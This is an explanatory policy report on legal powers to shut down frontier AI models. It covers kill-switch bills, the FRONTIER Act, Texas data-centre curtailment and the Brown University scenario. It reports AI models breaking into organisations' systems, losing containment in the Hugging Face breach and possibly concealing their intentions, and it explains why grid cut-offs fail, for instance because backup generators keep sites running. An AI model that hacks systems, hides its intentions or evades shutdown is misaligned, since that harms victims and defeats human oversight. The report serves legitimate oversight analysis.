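Lieu compares the power to product recalls. The Food and Drug Administration takes contaminated food off the shelves and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration orders recalls of defective cars, so he sees no reason why AI should be "the one machine we cannot turn off". Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, says no current law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models.

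The recall comparison works better in principle than in practice. Car-safety regulators have spent decades learning how cars fail and can test one themselves. CISA knows a lot about attacks on networks, but in 2026 most of the government's experience testing frontier models was at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. The bill would involve the center by requiring consultation with the Secretary of Commerce, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could overrule the center's experts without giving a reason.

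Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the proposals for kill switches leave "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the secretary as the person who would use the switch, but it is much less complete on when a shutdown would be justified. It does not require a written finding or a technical assessment before an order, and it sets no standard of proof. The secretary must send Congress a report that covers the determination, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require it to be made public.

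Some of the triggers would be hard to prove. Investigators can count deaths and estimate damage, but to show that a model concealed its "intention" they would have to establish what it intended, and researchers disagree about how to do that. A model that leaves a step out of its log may be hiding something or may have made a mistake. The company would hold most of the evidence, which Homeland Security could subpoena, but in a fast-moving incident officials might have to choose between trusting the company and shutting down a model they did not understand.

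The figure supporters quote most often comes from a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which found, according to Lieu's office, that 86 percent of voters favour requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll shows support for making companies build a switch, but not whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

Some critics think the switch itself is the danger. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, a scenario it treats as science fiction. Under the bill, officials would send an order and the company's own employees would carry it out, so officials would hold no key that could be stolen. The critics' objection would be serious if the bill gave the government a remote control, as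 with the chip switches Nvidia opposed.

If a model locked out the company's staff, somebody would have to disconnect the machines or cut their power, but the bill gives the department no authority over data-centre owners or electric utilities unless they are covered companies.

### Hospitals and other users

Suppose a hospital uses software built on Wren to summarise patients' records, and an ambulance service uses it to help dispatch crews. The secretary orders Alder to shut Wren down because Wren has been attacking banks. Both lose the software at once, though neither did anything wrong and Wren may have been working well for them.

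The bill offers these users limited protection. When writing its rule, the department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and the rule could require companies to keep a backup or an earlier version ready. After an order, Alder would have to notify users "to the extent practicable". But this notice would come with the shutdown or after it, and might reach the firm that sold the software before it reached the hospital. No user is exempt or has a right to ask the secretary for an exception. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this interruption of service as the main worry for businesses.

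A narrower order would often be better. If the attacks on the banks came from a few accounts, Alder could suspend those accounts and leave the hospital alone. If the problem was in Wren itself, Alder could switch everybody to the previous model, much as Anthropic now passes blocked Fable requests to an older one. Lieu promises that officials would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but under the bill an order only has to be proportionate. The secretary need not try a milder measure first, though that requirement would be easy to add.

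Hospitals abroad would have even less protection, since the bill makes no provision for foreign users. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced it, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a news article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The act would make the diplomats' job harder, although allies would probably find a published law with defined triggers less alarming than another surprise letter.

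### What the companies have said

OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when a reporter asked them about the AI Kill Switch Act on the day it was introduced, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Neither appears to have taken a public position since. Google, Meta and the large technology trade groups do not appear to have commented either.

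The closest thing to a statement on the bill came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a month before the bill existed. He told the BBC that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal" and that he wanted more government policy on controlling AI development. His remarks are consistent with supporting H.R. 9917 or a quite different law.

In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups wrote detailed letters against SB 1047, which gave no official the power to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would give an official that power, so the silence is unlikely to mean that companies have no objections. They may not have needed to object publicly while the bill was still in committee. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also recently disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave them an obvious reason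 not to lead a campaign against kill switches.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a rival bill on the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill would require large developers to publish safety plans and undergo annual audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model.

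The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the secretary to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before using the emergency power. This means a present or impending risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must come from the model helping with a weapon, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

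| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Models in development or internal use | Apparently not covered | Covered |
| Warning before an order | Not required | Required, with a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent |
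| Length of an order | No limit | 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable |
| Conditions for lifting it | Not required | The order must state them |
| Burden of proof | Not specified | On the government, at a hearing |
| First chance to go to court | Immediately | After a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Maximum fine for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, with criminal penalties if wilful |

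The secretary can first issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the developer can see all the information behind the order. The secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons, and can renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. A model could be offline for as long as 135 days before the secretary had to make that new finding.

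This is close to what Anthropic asked for in June, and it has most of what H.R. 9917 lacks. An order can also apply only to particular people or uses, which would help the hospital. The main weakness is that courts generally cannot review a provisional order, so a developer could lose its best model for up to 45 days before a judge could assess the evidence. Under H.R. 9917, the developer could petition the D.C. Circuit on the first day.

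The FRONTIER Act also has a better answer to who can judge an emergency. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each have to retain an independent verification organisation. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these licensed bodies could examine a developer's unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary would then start with evidence from people who already knew the model. A reviewer that depends on a few large developers for business may be slow to accuse one of them, but the bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules and the power to revoke licences.

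This bill would apply better to a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Loss of control of a model is a reportable incident, with no general exception for tests, and emergency orders can cover internal use. The secretary could have issued an order only if the agent might have caused more than $1 billion of damage or dozens of casualties, a much higher bar than in H.R. 9917.

The two bills partly conflict. The FRONTIER Act would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such action only if it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act, and H.R. 9917 does not. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, Homeland Security could perhaps still act after a smaller incident, but not because a catastrophe was imminent. The exclusivity clause might not have stopped the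 June export order, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by the risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. Officials who preferred another statute would have an incentive to describe the danger differently.

### Pre-emption

The most contested part of the FRONTIER Act concerns pre-emption rather than shutdowns. Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary lists California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says he wants a national standard to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations". OpenAI used nearly the same phrase against SB 1047.

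The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it harmful overall. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning that states could not go further than the federal rules.

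The July bill is narrower and preserves some state laws, including those that protect minors. Its list of forbidden state rules does not include a shutdown requirement, so California could apparently still adopt the kill switch its experts are studying. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but the new text had not appeared by the end of the month.

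H.R. 9917 does not pre-empt any state safety laws. Lieu does not oppose pre-emption in principle, but he has said he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November he asked the industry whether it would rather have one set of federal rules or a different set from each state.

### Prospects in December 2026

At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the arrival of new members in January, and told Bloomberg Government that a "common sense idea" could pass then. Any bill that has not passed before the new members arrive lapses and has to be reintroduced.

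The bill looks unlikely to pass in December. It would have to get through both chambers in a few weeks and then go to President Trump, whose administration has argued that heavy restrictions on AI would hurt American competitiveness, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

The bill's chances should improve somewhat in January, when Democrats take control of the House. On November 18 they elected Lieu caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their leadership, so he will help decide which bills get a vote. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and a shutdown power could become part of it. It would compete for attention with a revised FRONTIER Act and a proposed ban on superintelligence. Lieu and Obernolte co-led the House's AI task force in the previous Congress,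 which may help if they have to combine their bills, but they would first have to agree on which department would hold the shutdown power.

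## Cutting electricity to data centres

The AI Kill Switch Act does not cover electric utilities. Texas already has a law for disconnecting data centres, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, but officials can use it only when the grid is short of electricity. In October 2026, researchers at Brown University concluded that no American official could lawfully and quickly cut a data centre's power because of what an AI system inside it was doing.

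### The Texas cut-off

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. When it runs short of electricity and has tried everything else, it tells utilities to disconnect customers, which engineers call firm load shed. Curtailment is an instruction to a large user to reduce or stop its use of electricity.

During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that SB 6 could prevent a repeat. The problem has grown since the storm. By June 2026, large users waiting to connect in Texas had asked for 438 gigawatts, several times the most the state has ever used at once, and almost 90 percent of that demand was for data centres (Walton 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). Developers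 will never build many of these projects, because they often apply for the same one in several places.

Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* contains three separate rules for reducing demand.

| Rule | Who it covers | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cut-off | Non-critical customers that connect directly to the high-voltage network after December 31, 2025 | During firm load shed | The utility curtails the site |
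| Backup power | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, if their backup can meet at least half their demand | Around an energy emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all its other tools | The customer runs its generators or reduces its demand |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers that use at least 75 megawatts | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | The customer uses less until the emergency ends or it can safely return |

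A site drawing 75 megawatts can run tens of thousands of AI chips. The state's Public Utility Commission may lower that threshold for the backup rule. The statute sets no minimum size for the compulsory cut-off, and the law firm Butler Snow's summary, *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, describes it as covering all non-critical users on the high-voltage network. Utility Dive, however, reports that the cut-off also starts at 75 megawatts.

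Each utility must agree on a procedure for the cut-off and have any necessary equipment installed before the customer connects. The law does not specify the equipment. In an emergency, ERCOT calls for the reduction and the utility carries it out, after conferring with the customer "to the extent feasible".

The backup rule lets a data centre leave the grid without stopping work. Its owner must tell the utility what generators it has, and ERCOT can require the owner either to run them or to use less electricity. The law does not exempt anyone from pollution limits, so an owner whose permit restricts its generators may have to reduce its computing instead.

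SB 6 has separate rules for data centres that draw power from an existing power station next door. The power station's owner must notify ERCOT, which studies the effect on the grid, and the commission can then require the data centre to use less power during certain events. If the power station can raise its output on demand, it must still be able to supply the grid with as much power as before when ERCOT expects an emergency. In July 2026 the commission approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that the data centre cut its power use quickly in grid emergencies. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) suggests that the order could become a template for similar sites.

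### What data-centre owners stand to lose

Data centre owners have several reasons to dislike being cut off. Cloud companies promise in their contracts that services will almost never fail, and a utility could make them break that promise by cutting their power. A sudden outage can damage equipment and wipe out hours of a training run. Backup generators are expensive to buy and maintain. The law firm McGuireWoods warned that SB 6 would raise large users' costs, might delay their connections and would expose some to more curtailment.

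The law addresses some of these concerns. A coordinated reduction is less likely to damage equipment than an abrupt one, and an owner with enough backup power can keep its promises to customers. Cost is harder to address, because only users who volunteer to reduce their demand are paid. Kavulla replies that large users should not put other customers at risk or, in his words, be "drinking the milkshake of all other Texas power customers". NRG sells electricity to many of those customers, so it has an interest in this view, but what happened during Uri supports it.

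The commission softened its rules for connecting large users before adopting them in September 2026. It dropped a non-refundable fee proposed in March and extended the deadlines for projects to start drawing power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). The commission could not have dropped the cut-off, because it is in the statute.

Grid operators also worry that data centres will disconnect without being asked. Many switch to backup power automatically when the voltage dips, which protects their equipment but can unbalance the grid. In July 2026 a group of data centres in Northern Virginia did this simultaneously. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) puts the lost demand at more than 3 gigawatts. That was about 3 percent of demand on the regional grid, and the disturbance reached as far as Chicago.

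Texas had adopted rules against this earlier that month. *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) reports that the state's Public Utility Commission voted unanimously to require data centres to "ride through" brief disturbances, in order to prevent cascading blackouts. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) quotes one of the commission's staff, who wrote that the danger grows "with the interconnection of each new large computational load". An official who wanted to stop an AI system by disconnecting several large sites at once would have to consider the same danger.

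ERCOT does not appear to have used the compulsory cut-off by early December 2026. Few data centres can be subject to it yet, because it covers only those connected since the start of the year, and Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections in August. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that he also ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect and threatened to refuse those that did not disclose their owners, finances and water use. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). Refusing connections does not affect data centres already running, but officials could learn from the audit who owns each new one.

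### Federal orders to use backup power

The federal government has a similar power under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Secretary issue temporary orders in an electricity emergency. In January 2026, during a severe cold spell, Secretary Chris Wright authorised PJM Interconnection to make data centres and factories switch to their backup generators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026). PJM runs the grid for more than 67 million people from Chicago to Virginia.

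Wright issued another order for PJM in May. According to Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* (2026), the order allowed this step only as a last resort, before or during a Level 3 alert, when rolling blackouts may occur. Between May and late July, the department gave six such authorisations to PJM and Southwest Power Pool, another grid operator. Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (2026) reports that neither had used them. PJM came closest in early July, when demand reached a record and PJM told large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes.

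Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, called the orders "probably a win-win", because running generators costs data centres something but spares them the blame for a blackout. People who live nearby may be worse off, because the generators pollute and what they emit in an emergency does not count towards a site's limits.

PJM also wanted a permanent rule. In August it proposed that new data centres of 50 megawatts or more be the first to lose power in a shortage unless they brought their own generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. In October federal regulators rejected a plan, apparently this one, to make data centres bear more of the burden in shortages, according to *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in a conservative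 magazine. Texas can enforce its rule without federal approval because its grid is largely outside federal regulation.

### The Brown University scenario

Colgan and colleagues, in their paper for Brown's Climate Solutions Lab, consider a different kind of emergency. A firm's adapted version of a frontier model spends several weeks breaking into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts taking money from them. The original developer cannot stop it, but officials can identify the building where it runs.

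The paper deliberately considers a moderately dangerous system, because officials might quickly disregard the law if a system threatened civilisation. Officials facing a moderate danger would be expected to follow the law, and the paper finds that if stopping the system meant cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

The paper puts cutting grid power last of its six steps because it is the least precise and the most costly. The first three steps are monitoring, revoking access and withdrawing the model, which depend mostly on the companies involved, and the last three are physical.

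| Step | Who would have to act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator may refuse or be unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Cut it off from the internet | Network companies, internet exchanges and the building's operator | There are many of them, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cut it off from the grid | The utility, the grid operator and the government | Backup power may keep it running |

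Electricity law is an obstacle to shutting down a dangerous AI model because it was written to manage the power supply. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules were not designed for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that can harm people thousands of miles away. Texas's SB 6 has the same limit. The state can cut grid power to a new data centre once the equipment is in place, but it can order a shutdown only during a power shortage, not because a model is dangerous.

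Section 202(c) looks like the best federal authority for cutting off a data centre's electricity, since it covers emergencies arising from shortages "or other causes". *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) shows that the Trump administration is willing to stretch the section, which Congress designed for wars and sudden emergencies. The administration has used it to stop utilities from closing old coal plants, and one utility's losses passed $100 million within months. But the section allows orders to connect facilities and to generate or deliver electricity, so an order to stop delivering it to one customer would stretch the section considerably further.

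Another section, which Congress added to the same Act in 2015, lets the president declare a grid security emergency after a cyberattack and the Energy Secretary order emergency measures. It would fit the Brown scenario better, because the system has broken into utilities. However, the measures have to protect the grid's reliability, so the section would be little help if the system had attacked only hospitals and banks.

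Even with a clear statute, several institutions would have to act in turn. Suppose the adapted system is a version of Wren in Castor's building. The Energy Secretary would instruct the grid operator, which would instruct the utility, which would disconnect Castor. Each might want its lawyers to read the order first, and the utility might want protection from a lawsuit by Castor or by the other tenants, who would also lose power. Grid operators and utilities have practised much of this sequence for power shortages, but nobody has a comparable routine for an AI emergency.

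Castor's building might then keep running as before. Data centres commonly store enough diesel for a day or more, and their owners arrange deliveries in case an outage lasts longer. The Virginia sites switched to backup power in July without anyone intending them to. The curtailment rules have a serious weakness in an AI emergency because they rely on backup power to keep the computers working. Officials would also have to turn off the generators to stop a model, and neither SB 6 nor Wright's orders provide for that.

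Cutting off grid electricity will probably become less effective as a way to control data centres. The Trump administration has urged data centres to bring, buy or build their own power so that other customers do not have to pay for it. Some companies plan to run data centres entirely off the grid, which would leave utilities with nothing to disconnect. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered data centre off the grid in West Texas, and that Microsoft and Chevron are planning one of about 2 gigawatts some 30 miles away.

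### Company cooperation and the courts

Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". They expect the companies to carry out a shutdown voluntarily or, if they refuse, a court to order one. This makes practical sense because the data centre's operator controls both the generators and the grid connection, and many server rooms have an emergency control that cuts both. The operator may also be able to turn off one customer's machines and leave the others running, which a utility usually cannot do.

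A judge can order the operator to cut the power without relying on electricity law. The government would still need a legal claim, but it would have several if an AI system were breaking into hospitals' computers. American judges can issue a temporary order within hours, without first hearing the other side. Prosecutors have used the courts this way against networks of hijacked computers. In 2011 the Justice Department obtained an order that let it take over the servers controlling the Coreflood network.

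But that case took preparation, and the owners of the criminal network it targeted did not come to court to defend it. In the Brown scenario, officials would first have to find the right building and convince a judge that the system inside it was responsible. The operator might dispute the evidence, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the operator's other customers. The paper warns that all this could take too long. Its conclusions are, if anything, optimistic, because it considers only systems that could not quickly start again elsewhere.

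Axios reported in September that President Trump had said of AI systems, "we always have something to stop them". The paper undermines that claim if he meant cutting off their electricity. If he meant asking a cooperative company to stop them, he is probably right in most cases, but the government would then be relying on the company.

The paper may still underestimate what officials could achieve, because companies often obey orders of doubtful legality, as the steel companies did in 1952 and Anthropic did in June. A utility that received an urgent order from the president would have less to lose than either, because it would be shutting down another company's business. But the data centre's backup generators would still be running, and an operator that had refused to cooperate would have no new reason to turn them off.

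Most current proposals do not address these problems. According to Colgan and colleagues, they cover who should decide to stop a system but not how to carry out the decision. Some of the information officials would need is already being gathered for other reasons. SB 6 makes large sites disclose their backup generators, and PJM has proposed a registry of large users that would record their locations and whether they brought their own supply. Both would help officials find out whom to call and how long a building could run without the grid, though neither would reveal which models run there.

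### Whether AI companies would accept the same terms

Data-centre operators accept curtailment partly because it helps them open new sites sooner. Utilities can often connect a customer faster if it agrees to use less electricity when supplies are tight, and the largest cloud companies would rather run on diesel for a few afternoons than open late. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) describes both sides as willing to make this exchange, though they have not settled on common rules.

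Engineers can also measure the trigger for curtailment. A grid operator knows from minute to minute how much spare electricity it has, and a Level 3 alert does not depend on its opinion of any customer. Few of the triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act are as easy to measure. The exceptions are deaths and financial losses, and waiting for those would defeat much of the purpose of an emergency power. Curtailment also applies to a whole class of users and implies no wrongdoing, whereas an AI shutdown would single out one company and help its competitors.

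Grid emergencies are short. Heat waves strain supplies for some hours of the day, and even Winter Storm Uri lasted only days. An AI investigation could easily take longer, because someone has to work out why the system misbehaved and then test a repair. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days in June even though the company knew about the jailbreak from the start. A fixed time limit would help, but an official who still thought the system was dangerous when it expired would want to renew it.

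Rules set in advance would be easier to adapt to an AI emergency. Texas settles the procedure and installs the equipment before a site connects to the grid, when the owner has good reason to agree. A state could add an AI emergency to that procedure, specifying who may give the order, who at the data centre must answer the phone and how to turn off the generators. The owner could then raise its objections before an emergency instead of during one. To cover off-grid sites, the state would have to attach the requirement to something other than grid connection, such as a building permit.

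Texas pays customers who volunteer to cut their electricity use, but paying a developer to switch off a dangerous model would reward it for having built one. It makes more sense to pay the data centre's other tenants, who would lose service through no fault of their own. The government could try to recover that money from the developer later.

Under most curtailment plans, a data centre's computers keep running on backup power, so its customers notice nothing and its operator keeps earning revenue. A shutdown order would turn off the computers, interrupt service to customers and stop that revenue. An operator's willingness to run its generators on a hot afternoon, when electricity demand is high, is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a shutdown order.

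## Company proposals for government power over AI training

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the US government be able to stop a company from training a model on its own machines. This power would let officials intervene much earlier than a power to disconnect a data centre in an emergency would.

AI companies had made similar requests in 2023. That May, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety rules. The same month, Microsoft proposed that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as power grids, have "safety brakes" and run only in licensed data centres, whose operators could also apply the brakes. Microsoft owned many of the data centres likely to qualify, so it could have gained customers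 from the rule.

Neither company appears to have renewed those proposals in 2026. In May 2025 Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a release. A few hours after Amodei published his proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which companies would raise only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh (2026) compares the two essays in *AI*, a newsletter post, and notes that OpenAI's includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. That week Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that "there is no path forward without regulation" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), which is a much vaguer request than a licence for each data centre.

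### The call for a slowdown

In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They wanted governments to be able to arrange a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

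On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the slowdown itself. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer. He also cited the Hugging Face breach, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but with no better values, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

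Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. By 2026, he argued, researchers could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that those governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

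Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Parekh also lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as a supporter and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a dissenter. Huang had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, since it could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. On September 29 the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves.

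### The five rules Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a five-part law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Rule | What it would require | Who would check or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | The company, which would share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators |
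| Testing and auditing | Tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks | A government agency or licensed private testers, with government power to block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's for outsiders, on the model of bank supervision | The evaluators, who would check that safety practices work as described |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model helps to improve the next one | Congress, which would write the wait into law |
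| Pacing | Safety and security that keep up with a model's abilities | A qualified agency, which could block training or deployment |

The power over training is the largest change from Amodei's position five months earlier. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and asked for a power to block their deployment. But blocking deployment would not stop an unreleased model from misbehaving, as in the Hugging Face breach, or from being stolen. It also would not affect models that companies keep internal, and VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

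Parekh argues that the testing and pacing rules together come close to requiring a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent. In this respect Anthropic's position in 2026 resembles Altman's in 2023. The proposal would give officials more discretion than the AI Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act, since they could act without waiting for an incident or an imminent catastrophe.

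That discretion would be hard to use well. An agency can't test a model before it is trained, so it would have to decide whether to allow a training run based on forecasts, or test partly trained versions and stop the run if one performed too well. It would also have to judge whether safeguards "match" a model's abilities, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions, which Anthropic also demanded after the June export order. A process can make officials explain a bad decision, but they would still need a standard to judge by, ideally one the company knew before it spent money on training.

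Amodei rejects several other measures:

- He calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the technology has great benefits, and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.
- He no longer favours limiting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, an option he floated in September. He prefers thresholds based on a model's abilities, since they reward a company for making its model safer.
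- He opposes a federal law that would broadly override state safety laws. It should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports.
- He does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness, but he also doubts that lawsuits alone can keep AI safe.

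### How the speed limit would work

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, finishes a much stronger version of Wren and wants to use it to design its successor. Under a 90-day wait, Alder's staff and older models could keep working on the successor, but the new version could not help until the wait ended.

Each round of self-improvement would therefore take at least as long as the wait. The wait would have little effect while a new generation takes many months to build, but it would slow development greatly if AI could build one in days. A 90-day wait would allow about four rounds a year and a 60-day wait about six, no matter how quickly AI could build new models.

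Anthropic has adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable, which would allow 26 such waits a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 partly to pressure from investors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier that month. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wants AI companies to stop altogether and can hardly find words for Anthropic's offer. He supposes that dangerous AI might be six model generations away once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while six waits of 90 days would add about a year and a half.

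Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, and either company could reverse its decisions without anyone else's approval.

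A legal wait would be hard to enforce without the embedded evaluators. Anthropic lets a new model work on safety and security immediately, and a model that repairs faulty training code for a safety team may also speed up the next training run. Someone inside the company would have to see what the model was doing and classify the work. Lawmakers would also have to define "significantly more capable" so that a company could not avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

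### Permission to slow down

Republican leaders responded to the September essay by saying that the companies could slow down on their own. Trump's adviser David Sacks told Amodei to go ahead and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies had a responsibility to make AI safe, but he opposed a moratorium and warned about China. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, said the administration was studying a kill switch but wanted the private sector to run any slowdown. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, also ruled out a moratorium but said the federal government should play "a much bigger role".

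Anthropic and OpenAI have since slowed some of their work without a law requiring it, which partly supports Johnson. Their steps also show how little a company may be willing to do alone. Amodei notes that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waited 90 days while its rivals did not could fall behind. Competitors who agreed to wait together might violate antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to limit competition. Amodei was probably referring to this in September when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Sacks's reply addresses neither problem.

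Trump's statements about AI's danger have shifted more than his statements about regulation. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that on September 14 he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and the Associated Press quoted him calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In October he set up an AI task force under the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported in early November that he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Amodei's proposal is robust regulation by any normal definition, and a bill based on it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

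### Which companies the rules would burden

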